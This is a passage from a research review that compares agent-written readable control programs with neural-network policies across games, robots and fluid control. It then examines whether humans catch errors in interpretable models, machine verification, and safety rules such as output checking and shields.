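At 387 points the program was already good at returning the ball. Weng notes that a person might have kept improving its aim, but the agent saw from the video and the log that the ball was repeating a loop. The sideways shift moves the target in the example by 12 pixels, from 115 to 127, so the ball hits a different part of the paddle and leaves at a new angle. The last rule multiplies the shift by the number of steps left divided by eight, so four steps before the ball lands, the shift has shrunk to 6 pixels.

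No player can score more than 864, so both gaps are zero for this program. Codex later replaced the memory reading with code that finds the ball and paddle by their colors on the screen, and this version also reached 864 after seven games. Weng points out that those seven games don't measure how fast the agent learns from images, because it had already worked out the strategy.

### Fifty-seven games without supervision

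Because results from one game are weak evidence, Weng ran the procedure on 57 Atari games. Each game got three runs with the screen image as input and three with the game's memory, for 342 runs in total. Every agent received the same instructions and worked without human help. The instructions prohibited training a network or reading the game's source code, and every step of play counted toward a limit of 20 million frames.

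On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the programs had a median of 0.83 when the better kind of input was used for each game. Networks trained with two standard implementations of PPO had medians of 0.80 and 0.98. The programs were well ahead early on, with a median of 0.32 from images after about a million steps, but this comparison leaves out the computing the language model used to write the programs.

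The networks were much better on Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. The programs did relatively well on Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. A better program for Road Runner may well exist, because the trees in *ReShap* roughly matched two networks on that game, and a program can contain a tree.

The clearest failure was Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves to reach a key before scoring any points. One run produced a program that scored 400 points by playing a fixed list of 86 moves without reacting to the screen. If anything in the room were in a different place, the program could not recover. Weng thinks that games like this need programs that can plan, remember their progress and recover from mistakes. Standard deep reinforcement learning also does badly on this game, so the failure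 is more evidence of the difficulty of long plans than of a limit of readable policies.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the strongest Atari agents score far higher than these two baselines. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports a median of 4.09 for its method over 56 games. PPO reached 1.73 in the same paper, probably because it trained for longer. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures agents against human world records and gives medians of 65% for LBC, one of the strongest agents, and 44% for Agent57. The programs' 0.83 therefore matches a modest network, and the best networks score several times higher on the usual scale.

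Reading the game's memory didn't give much of an unfair advantage. After 9.7 million steps, the median was 0.59 for runs that used memory and 0.81 for runs that used images. The lack of randomness is a bigger concern. Researchers often make a game repeat the player's last action at random moments so that a memorized sequence fails, but Weng switched this off. An agent can also fit its program to the particular games it practices on. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of search, guards against that by scoring the final program on games the agent never sees.

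Taking the best run for each game raises the programs' median score to 1.18. A user who ran the agent once couldn't expect that score, because it comes from picking the best of six runs after the fact. The best run is still the right one for measuring the representation gap, though some of those runs may have succeeded by memorizing.

### Walking robots and the lander

Weng also reports high scores on simulated robots. For the four-legged Ant, Codex wrote a rhythmic gait that swings the legs in opposite phase and corrects the heading. Tuning raised its return from 2,292 to 3,162. Codex then added planning, so that at every step the program simulates dozens of small variations on its next few movements in MuJoCo, the simulator that runs the task, and makes the first movement of the best one. The return rose to about 6,000, which Weng describes as common for deep reinforcement learning. On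 HalfCheetah, a program of the same type averaged 11,837, more than the 8,898 of Ringer and Tokic's network, although the versions of the task may differ.

Nearly half of the Ant program's return came from planning with the simulator, which is an essentially perfect model of the robot. A standard network policy does not use the simulator while it runs, and no such model exists for a real robot. It is therefore fairer to compare networks with the program's gait alone, which achieved about half the return that networks commonly do. Planning also makes a program harder to predict, as search does in Stockfish.

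The lander needs no simulator. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, had the language model GPT-4o write and revise landing programs. In simplified form, their best one works like this:

```
height above 0.6:   main engine if falling faster than 1.0; otherwise correct the tilt
height 0.2 to 0.6:  main engine if falling faster than 0.5; otherwise correct drift and tilt
height below 0.2:   main engine if falling faster than 0.2; otherwise move toward the pad
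```

Anyone reading the program can see that the permitted speed drops as the craft gets lower. The program's return exceeded 200 in 70% of landings, compared with 60% for a PPO network, but its average return was 144 and the network's was 214. Guo and colleagues emphasize the success rate, but they scored policies over ten landings, and if the success rates come from those ten, the program succeeded in only one more landing than the network. The program's average is probably lower because the search failed to find a better program, since the logistic regression in *ReShap* nearly matched a PPO network on the lander and a program can compute the same weighted sums.

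Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, gave a language model pictures of each attempt as well as its score. The resulting programs performed about as well as PPO did with the same number of practice runs, both on the lander and on a car-racing task with 96-by-96-pixel images as input.

### Fluid control with equal budgets

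In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) tested the method on 13 simulated tasks in which a controller acts on a moving fluid, for example to reduce the drag on a cylinder. They removed several advantages that the programs had in Weng's tests. The agents got the same observations, rewards and amount of simulation as the networks, and attempts that an agent stopped early still counted against its budget. Garnier and colleagues also threw out any program that copied the simulator to plan ahead, read hidden variables or loaded a trained network.

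The best program beat the best of three deep reinforcement learning methods on eight tasks, matched it on two and lost on three. In a turbulent channel, the program reduced drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the best network. The language model cost about $12 per task.

One of the winning programs steadies a thin film of liquid running down a wall. Sensors measure the flow upstream of each of five jets, and the jets push against the waves that form in the film. The whole controller fits in a few lines, with the constants rounded here:

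```
shape   = mean - 0.585 × slope + 0.922 × bulge - 0.228 × last
command = 0.026 - 0.348 × (shape 11 steps ago) × 0.95^j
output  = 0.16 × command + 0.84 × previous output
```

The first line describes the wave in front of jet number *j*. Mean is the average reading relative to undisturbed flow, slope is the last reading minus the first, bulge is the middle reading minus the average of the two ends, and last is the final reading. A command smaller than 0.05 in either direction counts as zero. Suppose that a crest gives readings of 0, 0.3 and 0 above normal:

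```
shape   = 0.1 + 0.922 × 0.3      =  0.377
command = 0.026 - 0.348 × 0.377  = -0.105   (for j = 0)
```

A trough of the same size gives a command of 0.157, so the jet pushes the other way. The program delays its response by 11 steps because a wave takes time to travel from the sensors to the jet, and an immediate push would hit the wrong part of the film. The agent worked this out from its trials, without a hint. The last line smooths the output so that the jet doesn't jerk.

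A fluid engineer can judge this structure but not whether the constant 0.922 is right, because Garnier and colleagues warn that the constants are not a physical model of the film. The structure also worked in a version with ten jets. The agent shortened the delay to 8 steps and changed three other constants, and after about 500 further runs its controller beat the best network there too.

One of the three losses was in using jets to reduce a cylinder's drag, where the program scored slightly below the best network over the usual 80 steps. When Garnier and colleagues extended the runs to 400 steps, the PPO network became unstable soon after passing the length of its training runs. The program stayed stable, but so did a network trained by another method, SAC, so we can't attribute the program's stability to its readable form.

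### A formula in Google's data centers

Google has used a rule of this kind in production. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions go into the next round of prompts. One of its programs helps to decide which machine in a data center should run a new job. For every machine with enough room, the rule works out what share of the free processor time and of the free memory the job would take:

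```
score = -(cpu + memory + memory/cpu + cpu/memory)
```

The job goes to the machine with the highest score, other things being equal. Compare three machines for the same job:

```
                           cpu    memory    score
half of both               0.5     0.5      -3.0
half of the cpu only       0.5     0.1      -5.8
a tenth of both            0.1     0.1      -2.2
```

The two ratios add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more than 2 otherwise. The rule therefore gives a low rank to machines where the job would use up one resource and leave some of the other idle, and among balanced machines it ranks emptier ones higher. According to Google DeepMind, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing worldwide, and by May 2025 it had been running for more than a year.

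Google said it liked the code because people can interpret it, debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. It preferred the formula to a deep reinforcement learning approach and said the formula also performed better, but it published no figures for that approach, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The task suits a short rule because both inputs are named quantities and the scheduler has already excluded machines without enough room, so a poor score wastes capacity but can't put a job where it doesn't fit.

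### Contests against human programs

Competitive games are harder because a good policy has to do well against other good policies. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AAArena, a benchmark of 12 games from Tsinghua University's yearly programming contest. Agents read the rules, write a program and improve it by playing against 1,920 programs submitted by human contestants. Each agent may use 128 test matches against opponents it chooses and 16 evaluations against a game's full field.

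The strongest agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 5.5, took first place in six games. None of the seven agents won any of the other six, although the best of them came second in one and fifth in two. Five of the six wins were in the half of the games with the shortest rules. But longer rules don't necessarily make a game harder to play, since chess has shorter rules than most of these games by the same count.

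In one game, Dorado, players mine gold, recruit heroes and attack each other's bases. The model GLM-5.3 climbed from 41st place to second. It first changed its program to stop counting dead miners as occupying a mine and to spread the living ones out, because two heroes in the same mine dig no more gold than one. That took it to 14th. It then changed the program to spend upgrades on two heroes instead of the whole group, which took it to third. A person reading the program could have suggested either change.

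Yang and colleagues tripled GLM-5.3's practice budget on four games where it had done poorly. Two of its programs did not improve, and the other two rose from 26th to 19th and from ninth to sixth.

AAArena compares agents with human programmers. Yang and colleagues leave the comparison with neural networks for later, so AAArena doesn't measure how much capability is lost by requiring a readable policy. But in the six games where a human program ranked first, a better program than the agent's exists, so the agent's shortfall in those games is at least partly a failure to find a better program.

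### Programs against the models that write them

In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote complete Python policies for 16 one-player text games, revising each program about 89 times on average. The programs averaged a reward of 0.870. When the models chose each move themselves instead of writing a program, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.673 and the much larger GPT-5.2, with its reasoning set to high, scored 0.844.

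The programs' advantage over GPT-5.2 is slight. They won three games, lost five and tied eight, and GPT-5.2 played each game only five times. GPT-5.2 also played without practice, while the programs had been through dozens of revisions. The programs' clearer advantage is cost, since they were almost free to run and testing GPT-5.2 cost about $640. Lou and colleagues did not try writing whole policies as code for two-player games, which they consider much harder because the program has to reason about its opponent.

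Direct play is even harder when the game keeps running while the model thinks. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 170 tasks from 34 such games, in which the player sees only the screen. A language model wrote programs to play them and revised the programs over at most eight one-minute attempts. The best program from each run got 47.8% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 30.9% for a small network that Qiu and colleagues had trained to play such games directly. A program can react quickly because it doesn't have to call the model. One that plays the puzzle game 2048 responds in about five milliseconds.

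This comparison favors the programs, because it counts the best of up to eight attempts for them but a single, longer attempt for the network. Taking the best of four attempts raises the network to 44.6%, still below the programs. On 31 of the tasks, the same language model both wrote programs and played directly. Its programs averaged 32.3% and its direct play 26.5%, but the best of four direct attempts reached 36.9%, so choosing the best attempt could explain the programs' whole lead in that test. The programs may also call ready-made tools for analyzing images, and reading a program doesn't necessarily reveal how those tools work.

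### Cooperation, and a possible limit

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) pairs programs written by coding agents with partners they have never met. Networks that train only with copies of themselves tend to develop conventions that fail with other partners. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, such networks averaged 172 points with their own copies and 36 with networks from other training runs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 and 196, respectively. Coding agents' programs also did best with unfamiliar partners in the other five kitchens and in the card game Yokai.

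In the card game Hanabi, by contrast, the programs scored lower than the best networks. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints, for a joint score of at most 25. When playing with copies of themselves, the programs averaged between 18.6 and 21.9, depending on the model and its instructions, while the best networks averaged 24.5. The programs also did worse with partners from other runs, scoring at most 21.1 compared with 24.4 for the best networks, even though they were meant to play well with unfamiliar partners.

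Chirra and colleagues suspect that Hanabi is hard for programs because it depends on memory. A good player keeps revising a guess about its own cards using every hint and move so far, as well as the hints a partner chose not to give, and these updates are hard to write as explicit rules. If this is right, programs of reasonable length can't represent Hanabi policies as good as the networks'. The evidence is only suggestive, because each agent had two hours to write its program while the networks practiced over billions of steps. Chirra and colleagues also expect better models to narrow the gap.

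Training a network to play well while rewarding it for choosing the program's moves also closed the gap. The network scored 24.3 when playing with copies of itself, and it did better than either parent when paired with a bot that follows human conventions. But the policy that runs is a network, and the program describes only some of its behavior.

### The two gaps, and the length of the programs

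Coding agents have narrowed the search gap on many tasks and made it easier to see. Garnier and colleagues gave four agents the same seven tasks, inputs and budget. The average normalized score was 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.13 for Codex. Both wrote the same kind of program, so the difference comes from search. In another test, Garnier and colleagues replaced a few sensors near the cylinder with measurements from the whole flow, and the best score fell from -0.12 to -0.33. A program given the whole flow could in principle compute the sensor readings and ignore the rest, so the extra information seems only to have made good programs harder to find.

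A failed search by an older method is therefore now even weaker evidence against readable policies. Failures by these agents are also weak evidence, since better models have replaced most of the agents within the year.

Heuristic learning also fits Sutton's lesson, because it is a general search that can use more computing. When Guo and colleagues raised the number of calls to the language model from about 45 to 200, the return on the lander rose from 67 to 144. However, the agents start with human knowledge, because they were trained on a great deal of what people have written about games and control.

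The representation gap is harder to judge. It is zero for Breakout. On ten of the 13 fluid tasks, programs did at least as well as the networks that Garnier and colleagues trained, but a gap could remain because nobody knows the best possible return on those tasks. On Atari as a whole, the strongest networks are far ahead of any program so far. Hanabi is the best candidate for a gap that better search won't close.

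As with trees, the gap depends on how large a program may be. Ringer and Tokic measured how the return changes as a tree shrinks, but none of these studies does the same for programs, and the lengths vary widely:

| Program | Length |
|---|---|
| Google's scheduling rule | One formula with four terms |
| Falling-film controller | Three formulas with nine constants |
| Lander | 59 lines |
| Breakout | At least 14 adjustable numbers, plus the code that uses them |
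| Dorado | At least 477 lines |

Programs don't always grow as they improve. The lander program shrank from 80 lines to 59 during the search because later revisions removed unneeded logic. Weng thinks the number of lines is a poor measure of how easy a program is to maintain. A 500-line program with separate parts and good tests may be easy to maintain, while an 80-line program in which every line affects every other may be a "time bomb". But Weng's standard is whether a coding agent can keep the program working, which is easier to meet than whether a person can check it.

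## Whether people catch more errors in a readable model

Giving up performance for a readable policy makes sense only if people who read it find errors they would otherwise miss. Researchers often assume that readers will find such errors when the policy is a tree or a linear rule. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that no type of model is readable at every size. By the strictest standard, a model is readable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs in a reasonable time. People may disagree about what is reasonable, but only within a few orders of magnitude, so a linear rule with a million weights would take too long by anyone's judgment.

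People can misread small models too. Lipton points out that a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether old age, infancy and weak immunity are also inputs. A reader who saw a positive weight might think the vaccine causes flu, when the reason for the weight may be that frail people get vaccinated more often.

A model's inputs can also be obscure. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a bank that rejects a loan because the applicant's "character" is too low. The rule is short, but nobody can check it without knowing how the bank measures character. They asked people to rate how well they understood each input, then built models from the inputs with better ratings. They have not yet tested whether users understand the resulting models better.

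### Spotting a bad prediction

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested whether a readable model helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and some people saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

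The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and set the price much too high. People who saw the weights could have worked this out, but they corrected the prediction less than people who saw no weights:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the price |
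|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the country | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced each apartment before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

People who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions, so they did understand how it worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment itself. The last two experiments fit this explanation. In the third, people had already looked at each apartment on its own, although they may also have clung to their first estimate. In the fourth, the warning pointed out the odd combination of rooms.

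The participants were members of the public who priced one apartment at a time. The researchers designed the odd apartments after seeing from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. The weights helped them find this flaw but hindered the participants, who were using the model to make decisions. Inspecting a policy before anyone uses it is closer to what the researchers did than to what the participants did.

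In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested whether simple models are easier to understand. They recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The school group saw models that predict whether a student will fail, and the real-estate group saw models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear rule, and one random forest, with or without a chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction. They guessed each model's answer for a new case and named its most important input. On average, people did no better with the readable models and found them more confusing. Those who saw a tree often named the input at the top, even when another one mattered more.

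This is weak evidence about finding errors. Everyone received a summary of each input's importance, and a model whose outputs usually match common sense is easy to predict without knowing how it works. A teacher can guess that a model will flag a student with many absences and past failures. Such guesses are most likely to be wrong when the model has learned something strange, which is when a safety check matters most. Bell and colleagues also warn that some people misunderstood the second task and named the most important input for the particular student or house they were shown.

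### Judging rules for a robot

Control tasks are harder to check, because a reader has to work out what the rules allow over a whole sequence of actions. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who stood still. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, which is a set of rules that blue's route must obey. They had to decide whether every route that obeyed the rules would win. An invented example:

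```
at every step:       stay off the squares that red players occupy
by step 15 at most:  reach the flag
```

The specification is invalid because a route that reaches the flag but never brings it home still satisfies these rules, although many other routes that satisfy them lead to a win.

The 62 participants each judged 30 cases and were right 45% of the time. They chose among three answers, because a specification could also be invalid by being impossible to obey. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

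People tended to approve the specifications they read, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it, even though a single losing route would make the specification invalid.

A plainer format did not clearly help. Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy, although people preferred the text. Participants who knew formal logic better tended to score higher, but the 13 who knew it best were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Greenman and colleagues had earlier tested students and researchers trained in this kind of logic, who did better at an easier task, judging whether a single run obeyed a rule. They too had more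 trouble with runs that broke the rule.

The game was new to everyone, and professional inspectors would have more practice and more at stake. Still, the claim that such rules are readable already had little support. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made the claim, and none had tested it on anyone but its own authors. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) avoids the problem by having people label example runs and answer questions in plain language instead of reading formulas. A program then works out the rule.

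None of these experiments tested people on policies written by coding agents, which can be hundreds of lines long.

### Errors that readers have found

People have found errors by reading models. Rudin says the engineers' corrections to her manhole data made the predictions more accurate overall, so readability improved performance in that project. She gives no figures, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many errors the engineers would have noticed from the predictions alone.

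Reading a model can also reveal errors that ordinary tests miss. Lipton describes a model that predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was true of past patients, because hospitals had treated people with asthma more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given asthma patients less of the care that had kept them alive. The prediction would pass a test on past records, but a doctor who read the rule would object to it.

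In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a hidden error in agents that play Pong, a game researchers had trained networks on for about a decade. They trained agents to act on named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and converted each agent into a decision tree. The decision they traced in the Pong tree depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and its opponent's, and hardly at all on the ball. The opponent follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation above 0.99. An agent that tracks the opponent therefore plays well, and a spectator would see nothing wrong.

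To confirm the error, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores fell to the level of random play for both the trees and ordinary networks that played from the screen. Maps of the screen areas that influenced the networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the networks had appeared to play for the right reasons. Delfosse and colleagues then retrained the agent without the opponent in its inputs, and it could play whether or not the opponent was visible. Hiding the opponent would have exposed the error in any agent, but people had little reason to try this until they read the tree.

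Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the same error without retraining. Their method, INTERPRETER, copies a network into a small tree and prints it as a Python program. One of the six tests in the Pong program used the opponent's height. The researchers replaced this with the ball's, and the program played as well as before. It also kept its score in a version of the game where the opponent stops moving after each return.

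They also edited a program for the submarine game Seaquest. The manual tells players to rescue divers, but the reward came from killing enemies, so the policy rarely brought divers to the surface. They added one line that sends the submarine up whenever it has collected a diver, and the share of runs in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. Anyone watching the game could have noticed this error, so the readable form mainly made it easier to fix.

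Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy as easier to understand than the policies from three other methods. Such a rating doesn't show that they would have caught the error. Another of the programs shows how hard it can be to see what a short policy does. It reproduces an expert's schedule for fertilizing maize, which is to apply 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer about 40, 45 and 80 days after planting. None of those dates appears in the program. Its main test subtracts the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen. If that amount is the total applied so far, which would fit the schedule, the calculation runs like this:

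```
day 40, nothing applied yet:     0 - 40 = -40    below -39.5, so apply 27
day 45, 27 applied so far:      27 - 45 = -18    below -17.5, so apply 35
day 80, 62 applied so far:      62 - 80 = -18    below -17.5, so apply 54
```

The program matched the expert's actions every time in the simulation. But on this interpretation, if a farmer had already applied 20 units, the program would add 35 on day 38 instead of 27 on day 40. A reader could easily miss that, even though the program has only five tests.

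### Proof by machine

A computer can check a policy by proving that it has some property in every possible situation, whereas a test covers only the situations that someone tries. For a tree, the method is simple. Each leaf covers a certain range of inputs, so a program can go through the leaves and look for one that overlaps the situations of concern and holds a forbidden action. The three-leaf tree for the lander from the beginning of the report will do as an example:

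```
leaf 1:  falling faster than 0.3                       main engine
leaf 2:  falling at 0.3 or slower, tilt above 0.1      right engine
leaf 3:  falling at 0.3 or slower, tilt 0.1 or less    no engine
```

Suppose we want the main engine to fire whenever the craft falls faster than 0.5. Leaves 2 and 3 cover only slower falls, so the tree always does this, across infinitely many situations. Now suppose we want some engine to fire whenever the craft leans more than 0.1 in either direction. Leaf 3 includes a tilt of -0.4, where the tree does nothing, so the tree fails this check. Checking takes about one step per leaf, so a computer can quickly check a tree with thousands of leaves, far too many for a person to read.

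Networks take more work to check. In the most common kind, a unit outputs zero when its sum is negative. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the network is a linear formula and easy to check. But 10 units allow up to 1,024 combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, and 32 units allow more than four billion. Verification programs avoid trying them all. For example, if the tilt is between -0.1 and 0.1, a unit that computes 3 × tilt + 0.5 outputs between 0.2 and 0.8, never zero, so the program can rule out half of the combinations.

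Bastani and colleagues used formal proofs to check trees trained with VIPER. When they first tried to prove that one tree never loses a simplified version of Pong, they found a losing game. They repaired the tree by adding a test at the top, then proved that it never loses. They also proved that another tree keeps the pole stable in cart-pole. For a third, which plays Atari Pong, they calculated how much the inputs could change before the action changed.

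Proving that a policy never loses is harder than proving something about a single decision, because the proof needs a description of how the game or craft responds to each action and has to cover sequences of actions. A tree with 32 leaves allows up to 32 possibilities at each step, or about 10^15 sequences over ten steps, though most of these can't occur. If the description of the craft is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real craft.

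In their 2025 study, Kohler and colleagues tested how a network's size affects the time a proof takes. A useful question might be whether the lander ever pushes itself downward when it is close to the ground. They generated 500 random questions of this form for each task and timed the proofs in which the answer was "never". Proof times rose steeply with network size. All the networks were small, and the study did not time trees, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable. The result is evidence that smaller networks are easier to verify than larger ones, but not that trees are easier to verify than networks. Kohler and colleagues criticize Bastani's team for drawing the conclusion about trees from times measured with different software.

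Software can check the safety of some policies that people can't read, but only if it can handle both the network and the property being checked. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Later programs have handled image networks with millions of weights, though mostly for narrow properties, such as whether slight changes to one photograph can change its label. Proving a property for every possible input is much harder, since the worst-case time grows exponentially with the network's size.

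A proof also covers only the property someone thought to specify. Kohler and colleagues call it an open problem to design questions that cover every risk. Before anyone had read the Pong tree, few people would have asked for a proof that the agent can play without seeing its opponent. People must also write the property correctly, and Siu's participants often approved rules that allowed blue to lose. So reading and proof work best together. A reader may notice that a policy depends on something odd, and a computer can then search for every situation where that dependence changes the action.

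### Why length matters

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a person can't work out a model's decision in their head if the model has a very large number of simple rules, even though each rule is simple. Billa and colleagues limit the depth of their decision trees for the same reason, so that a person can inspect the whole model.

Programs are harder to check than their length suggests, because their rules can combine in many ways. A decision tree with 30 tests has 31 leaves, but a program with 30 if-statements in a row, each of which may change a quantity that later lines use, can have 2^30 paths, or about a billion. Such a program could fit on two pages and every line could be clear, but nobody could check every path.

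Three invented lines for the lander show how sensible rules can fail together:

```
target tilt = 0.2 against the drift if drifting fast, otherwise 0
if close to the ground: halve the target tilt
if the tilt is within 0.15 of the target: leave the side engines off
```

The first line makes the craft lean against a drift, the second keeps it nearly upright for landing, and the third saves fuel by ignoring small errors. If an upright craft is drifting fast close to the ground, its target tilt is 0.1. That is within 0.15 of its current tilt of 0, so the side engines stay off and the craft hits the ground still drifting. A reader who approved each line separately would miss this failure.

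This kind of conflict occurred in Breakout, where Codex's rule for aiming to one side interfered with catching the ball. Codex had written the rule itself but found the problem only after playing more games.

The error in INTERPRETER's Pong program was in one of six tests. A similar error in the Dorado program, which has at least 477 lines, would probably be much harder to find, though none of the experiments on human readers measured how much harder. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length, but their longest specification had only 49 symbols.

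Dividing a program into parts helps if the parts affect each other only through a few named quantities. If a reader can check each part separately, three parts with ten if-statements each have at most 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 paths to check, instead of about a billion. But the reader has to know what each part should do with every value it might receive from the others. In the landing example, one part could set the target tilt and another could control the engines. A reader would approve both parts unless someone had specified that the engines must respond to a target of 0.1 when the craft is upright.

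## Where a safety rule should require a checkable form

A safety rule can require something people can check without requiring a readable policy. It can allow an opaque system but require that a simple program verify its outputs before they are used, or it can require a simple safeguard that blocks dangerous actions. These options reduce capability by very different amounts.

### Requiring a readable policy

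*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) proposes a law that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would ban black boxes (models that are secret or too complicated to understand) wherever a readable model performs equally well. Companies would have to look for a readable model before selling an opaque one. A weaker version would only require them to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

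Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. A learning program called CORELS found three rules that did about as well on records from Broward County, Florida:

```
predict an arrest within two years for
  men aged 18 to 20,
  people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses,
  and anyone with more than three earlier offenses
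otherwise predict no arrest
```

Long forms also lead to more typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. And anyone who reads the three rules can see that one depends on sex, which a court may find unacceptable.

However, COMPAS is a better argument against secrecy than against complexity. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that people could probably interpret it if its owner published it.

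Her ban is designed to give up little performance, since it applies only where a readable model is equally good. The main burden is finding that model, which takes skilled analysts and a lot of computing, although coding agents may now make this easier. It is also hard to define "equally good", because tests often can't detect small differences. Ignoring those differences under the law would allow some extra errors. But if any measured lead counts, a company can keep its black box because it happened to score slightly higher on a test.

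*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless absolutely necessary, and that it probably never is. Hospital warning scores are a difficult case for this view because the readable score NEWS misses roughly eight more patients per thousand than eCART, and nobody has shown that a readable model with eCART's inputs would close the gap.

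The EU's AI Act includes neither of Rudin's proposals. Its duties for "high-risk" systems include risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to come with instructions and to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A well-documented neural network could probably meet both requirements.

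These duties do not apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products, as Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains. Article 50, which also covers transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. It requires companies to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but neither requirement helps anyone check how a system makes decisions.

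### Checking the output

In 2026, AI systems wrote long mathematical proofs that the proof checker Lean accepted. Someone states the theorem in a formal language, and Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on how the AI found the proof, so the AI can be a network of any size and can fail many times before it succeeds. The only extra work is spelling out steps that a human mathematician would skip, and the AI can do that too.

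The same method works for programs that come with a proof that they meet a formal request. But checking the proof doesn't show whether the request matches what people want. Suppose an AI has to write a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the request requires only that no number in the result be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The request must also require the result to contain exactly the same numbers as the original list.

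People then have to read only the request, which is two lines long here, instead of the program. This is usually much less work, but they can still misjudge it, as the people who judged rules for capture the flag often did.

Some outputs are easy to check without a proof. A program can go through a factory schedule once and confirm that no machine handles two jobs at the same time and that every job visits its machines in the right order. The factory can then use a neural scheduler without trusting it. The check doesn't show whether the schedule is the fastest possible, but a slow schedule only wastes time.

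Many tasks have no such test. Nobody can state formally what makes medical advice good, so a checker could cover only parts of it, such as whether a dose is below the legal maximum. Whether a controller's action is acceptable depends on what may happen afterwards, so the checker needs a description of how the system moves.

### Overriding dangerous actions

A shield is a program that checks each action of a learned policy before the action takes effect. One kind in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) replaces the policy's action if and only if that action is unsafe. Another gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. With *S* as the set of safe states and *a* as the network's choice in state *s*, the first kind works like this:

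```
action = a            if every possible next state after a is in S
         backup(s)    otherwise
```

The set *S* must leave out all accidents, but that isn't enough. From every state in *S*, at least one action must keep the system in *S* whatever the environment does:

```
for every s in S there is an action b such that
    next(s, b, d) is in S for every disturbance d
```

The backup is an action of this kind. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) likewise defines safe states as those from which some strategy stays safe forever, whatever the environment does.

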